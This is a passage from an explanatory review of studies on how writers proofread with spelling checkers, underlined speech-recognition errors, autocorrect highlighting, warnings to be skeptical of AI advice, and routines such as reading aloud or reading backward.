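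Stronger editors improved by 30% on the easy passages at the lower threshold, but the averages don't show this because weaker editors did worse there. The setting made little difference to stronger editors on the difficult passages, and Gadala and colleagues suggest this was because some of the words were too hard even for them. A lower threshold also has a drawback for good spellers, who were no better than others at resisting false alarms.

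The statistical support for matching the threshold to the writer's ability is weak. The researchers tested this idea eight times, using two levels of difficulty, two measures of ability and two scoring rules, and only one result was significant (*p* = .040). If ability made no difference to which threshold was better, eight independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time, though the chance here is lower because the tests overlapped.

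That one test also measured ability by the errors people left in the same four passages. A lucky score at one setting could therefore place someone among the stronger editors and make that setting seem better for stronger editors. This bias cancels out only if chance affects scores equally at both settings, but on the easy passages scores varied more at the lower threshold. When the researchers measured ability with the separate dictation test, the result was not significant (*p* = .098).

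Their second hypothesis, that the best threshold depends on ability and difficulty together, had more support, with three of four tests significant. But it would be hard to apply, because the software would need information on both how well someone edits and how difficult the text is.

Letting writers choose the setting may not solve this. The 35 participants who preferred one setting picked the one they had done better with no more often than chance would predict. Good spellers chose no better than poor ones, and people for whom the setting had made a large difference chose no better than the others. Participants had received no feedback on their results, and such feedback might have helped. In an earlier study by Lehto and colleagues, which Gadala and colleagues cite, people who could adjust a threshold moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

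### Marking doubtful words in transcripts

The threshold experiment had no condition without marks, but two experiments on speech recognition did. When speech recognition software gets a word wrong, it writes another real word, so finding its mistakes is much like finding the errors that a spelling checker misses.

For *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008), Vertanen and Kristensson had 16 people each dictate 40 short paragraphs and click on the errors in the transcripts. For half the paragraphs, the program underlined words with low confidence scores, using a stronger red for lower scores. Varying the shade gives readers more information than marking every word below a single threshold the same way, because it shows which of the underlined words need more attention.

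| Errors | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful enough for a visible line | 81% | 92% |
| Not doubtful enough | 82% | 71% |
| All | 81% | 84% |

People found more of the underlined errors but fewer of the others, and the small overall gain could have been chance. The drop for unmarked errors was not quite significant either (*p* = .085), but it resembles the Pittsburgh result. Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that people stopped checking words that weren't underlined. The participants had just read each paragraph aloud, so they probably had few doubts about what the words should be. The drop therefore fits somewhat better with people searching less than with people taking a missing underline as a sign that a doubtful word was correct.

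In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025), 36 German speakers corrected three speech-recognition transcripts while listening to the recordings. One transcript had no underlining. The other two had words underlined using different confidence-score thresholds, which marked about 4% of the words in one and 13% to 21% in the other. Participants removed 47%, 48% and 45% of the errors respectively, and the differences could be due to chance.

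When there were few underlines, participants were more likely to edit underlined errors than other errors. When there were many, this tendency was no longer statistically reliable, and seven participants said they began to ignore the underlining after a while. A low threshold for underlining can therefore make the underlines less effective. However, participants heard each recording only once and had to keep up with it, so they had little time to search carefully in any condition.

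In both experiments the software often marked the wrong words, and Vertanen and Kristensson expected more accurate marks to help. *QE4PE* (2025) casts some doubt on that. It tested highlighting with professionals who correct machine translations and found that highlights made by people brought only limited gains over automatic ones. The editors also could not tell the two kinds apart. The study concludes that accuracy may not be what limits the usefulness of highlights, and proposes pairing them with suggested edits that show why a passage is doubtful.

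### Warnings and instructions to be skeptical

A warning is easy to give, and it should work if people rely on software only because they overestimate it. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a skeptical instruction in four experiments with 131 people at Paderborn University and online. Participants sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Some judged whether pictures were real or computer-generated, and others sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out.

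The researchers told both groups that the system was very good but made some errors, and that participants should use its advice. They told one group, in addition, that human intuition was useful for spotting the errors, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the system. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 45% before returning to 90%.

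| | Neutral instruction | Skeptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched right advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Answers that matched wrong advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |

The skeptical group gained slightly less from the advice overall. It benefited less from right advice and was not reliably protected from wrong advice. This is roughly what we would expect if the instruction made people a little more reluctant to accept advice but no better at judging it. The paper's abstract says the instruction made performance worse, but the effect was small and varied. One of the four experiments showed a benefit, one showed no effect and two leaned toward harm.

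Participants noticed when the advice got worse, and reported less trust and more distrust. When the advice improved, these ratings did not recover, but participants performed as well with it as they had at the start. A warning that lowers people's stated trust in a checker may therefore do little to change how they use it.

These results apply only partly to text. Participants had to give an answer for every image, while a writer can read past "rolls" without considering it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people accept wrong corrections than of how they overlook errors the checker missed. Doubt also did little to help participants who could not tell a real photograph from a generated one. A writer who doubts "rolls" can often fix it, so a warning might work better in proofreading.

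Nobody appears to have tested whether warnings help by warning only some of a group of proofreaders. Gadala and colleagues and Kuhn and colleagues told all their participants that the checker's marks could be wrong. So did the researchers whose students acted on more than half of Criterion's false alarms. A warning doesn't prevent such mistakes, but without an unwarned group, these studies can't show whether it reduced them.

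The timing of a warning may matter. Peters and Scharlau cite one study in which a disclaimer shown before people used a chatbot did not change their attitudes to its answers, and another in which disclaimers that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance. A checker could remind writers, just as it finishes, that it does not check for confused words such as "role" and "roll", but this idea is untested.

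### Teaching a proofreading routine

Unlike a general warning, a routine tells the writer what to do. McNaughton, Hughes and Ofiesh (1997), in *Proofreading for Students With Learning Disabilities*, taught one to three high-school students who had severe difficulty with spelling. It has five steps:

1. Start the spelling checker at the beginning of the document.
2. Read the words around each marked error, and look through all the suggestions before picking one.
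3. If the right word isn't there, try a closer spelling, replace the unknown letters with an asterisk or use a synonym.
4. Print the text and read it twice, first for wrong words, going sentence by sentence from the end, and then from the beginning for verbs that disagree with their subjects.
5. Type in the corrections and run the checker again.

The fourth step is meant to catch errors the checker misses. McNaughton and colleagues based it on research showing that people find targets better when they know what to look for and follow a fixed path. Reading the sentences in reverse order breaks up the flow of the text, but each sentence still gives enough context to reveal a wrong word.

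The researchers tested the students on passages of about 200 words with 20 errors. The checker marked 12 of the errors and missed the other eight, which were real-word errors. The students had the checker in the tests before and after the training. The table shows the share of errors they corrected.

| Student | Marked errors, before | Marked errors, after | Missed errors, before | Missed errors, after |
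|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart | 88% | 98% | 14% | 63% |
| Tammi | 78% | 92% | 10% | 63% |
| Wanda | 60% | 98% | 4% | 50% |

Before the training, the students corrected at most about one of the eight missed errors. Afterwards they corrected four or five. In their own essays, they corrected between 22% and 65% of their errors before the training and between 70% and 85% after it.

The study had no untrained group, but the researchers began teaching each student at a different time. This makes it less likely that improvement following each student's own training came from practice on the tests or ordinary schoolwork.

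Still, these results come from three students with unusual difficulties, and Tammi completed only one follow-up test on the prepared passages. The last test came about five weeks after the training, when Wanda was doing only 61% of the routine. Before the training, the students had found almost none of the errors the checker missed, so they had far more room to improve than a skilled writer would.

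McNaughton and colleagues did not test the steps separately, so the result might have come from reading backward, reading on paper, looking for one kind of error at a time, or just being told to read the text again. They chose paper because a 1984 experiment had found that people proofread better on paper than on a screen. But in Aguilera Rodriguez's more recent experiments, the medium did not by itself affect accuracy, so printing may now be unnecessary.

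### Highlighting automatic changes

Autocorrect needs a different remedy, because the writer may not know that a word has changed. Highlighting the changes would show writers where to look. Alharbi, Arif and colleagues (2019) built WiseType, a tablet keyboard that underlines automatic corrections in gray. Tapping one opens a menu of alternatives, including an option to undo the change.

Twelve people, ten of them second-language speakers of English, typed 23 phrases on this keyboard and 23 on a conventional one with the same autocorrect. The new keyboard reduced the average error rate in the finished phrases from 4.5% to 1.4% and raised typing speed from 16.8 to 19.9 words a minute.

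Much of that improvement may have come from something other than highlighting automatic changes. The new keyboard also marked grammatical errors, which the conventional one did not, and the researchers had planted such errors in half the phrases and asked participants to fix them. The scoring may also have favored the new keyboard, because the researchers judged the finished phrases with Microsoft Word and LanguageTool, and LanguageTool also marked the grammatical errors on that keyboard.

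On both keyboards, about one automatic correction in five was wrong. Alharbi and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong corrections participants left in place, so the effect of the gray underlining can't be judged. The overall result supports the keyboard as a whole, but highlighting automatic changes remains untested as a way to catch wrong ones.

The wrong kind of highlighting can also mislead writers. An early version put colored backgrounds behind automatic corrections and accepted suggestions. People in a pilot study mistook these words for errors and spent longer on the phrases, and some forgot what the colors meant. The researchers then underlined the changes instead and kept the bright backgrounds for errors.

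Software could also make people slow down before they accept a correction. Fleming modified checkers so that people had to type the right spelling themselves, but did so to test learning. Nobody appears to have tested whether typing a correction helps writers notice when it is wrong.

### Proofreading before turning the checker on

The students' routine began with the checker, which removes ordinary misspellings so that the writer can concentrate on the rest. Proofreading unaided first also makes sense, because the writer then has to search the whole text and settle doubtful words before taking any reassurance from the fact that the checker hasn't flagged them.

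The hypothetical skilled writer from the break-even calculation illustrates how much this might help. That writer finds 80% of the 20 misspellings unaided, and the checker marks 70% of them.

| How the writer works | Misspellings left | Errors added by false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a checker | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| With the checker on throughout | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Unaided first, then with the checker | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

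Reading before running the checker catches more errors here because the writer searches with full vigilance and the checker then catches 70% of the remaining errors. In practice the checker would catch fewer, since people and checkers tend to miss the same difficult words.

The benefit also depends on the writer proofreading carefully the first time. If writers find only 60% of the errors unaided, rather than 80%, because they know the checker will run later, the total goes back up to 4.2. Mammography gives some reason to worry about this. The most accurate film readers in the British trial did worse on difficult cancers with the software, even though they were told to examine the films first.

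No experiment appears to have compared the two orders in proofreading, so advice to turn the checker off for the first reading is plausible but untested. Reading twice also takes longer, so a fair test would have to give both orders the same total time.

### Reading aloud, waiting and second readers

The evidence for reading aloud is better. *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (Nebel, 2022) describes an experiment by Cushing and Bodner in which people proofread passages silently, aloud or in a typeface designed to be hard to read. Each passage had one to five errors of grammar or word choice, which the researchers chose because checkers are less likely to find them. People found far more errors when reading aloud than in either other condition.

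The difficult typeface should also have slowed people down, so a slower pace may not be the whole explanation. Reading aloud forces people to say each word, including the short ones that silent readers often skip. It probably helps less when writers confuse words that sound alike, such as "role" and "roll."

People did not notice the benefit of reading aloud. They rated it about as good as reading silently, both before and after the task, so writers are unlikely to discover the advantage for themselves. The experiment compared ways of reading, so it does not show whether reading aloud makes up for what writers lose with a checker on, when the lack of marks may still reassure them.

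Reading aloud may not help everyone. Moran, in *Connections Between Reading and Successful Revision*, found that students with adequate or good reading skills wrote in a better style if they reread their drafts aloud while revising, but poor readers did not. Moran judged style, not the number of errors, so the finding is only a hint about who would benefit from reading aloud when proofreading.

*Proofreading familiar text* removed a possible flaw in Levy's 1983 experiments and still found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. This is evidence against the common advice to put a text aside and return to it with fresh eyes, at least when someone else wrote the text. The main evidence for waiting is Daneman and Stainton's small experiment, in which a two-week delay helped writers, but later work gave that result only weak support. None of these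 studies tested a delay after using a checker.

Asking someone else to read the text is also untested as a remedy for reliance on checkers. In Burgoyne's experiments, students were not clearly better at finding errors in another person's essay than in their own, so the main advantage would be that the text is searched twice. Suppose the writer and a second reader each miss 40% of the errors that the checker leaves unmarked. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 16% of those errors. The real figure would be higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Seeing no underlines may also reassure the second reader, as it does the writer, which is a reason to send a printed copy or turn the marks off.

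Macmillan's textbook page advises students to proofread carefully after running the checker and to search for pairs of words they know they confuse, such as "there" and "their". It cites no test of either suggestion. The second has a clear advantage because a word processor's search finds every "their" in the document, even if the writer is tired or trusts the checker. The writer still has to judge whether each one is correct, and searching doesn't help with confusions the writer doesn't know about.
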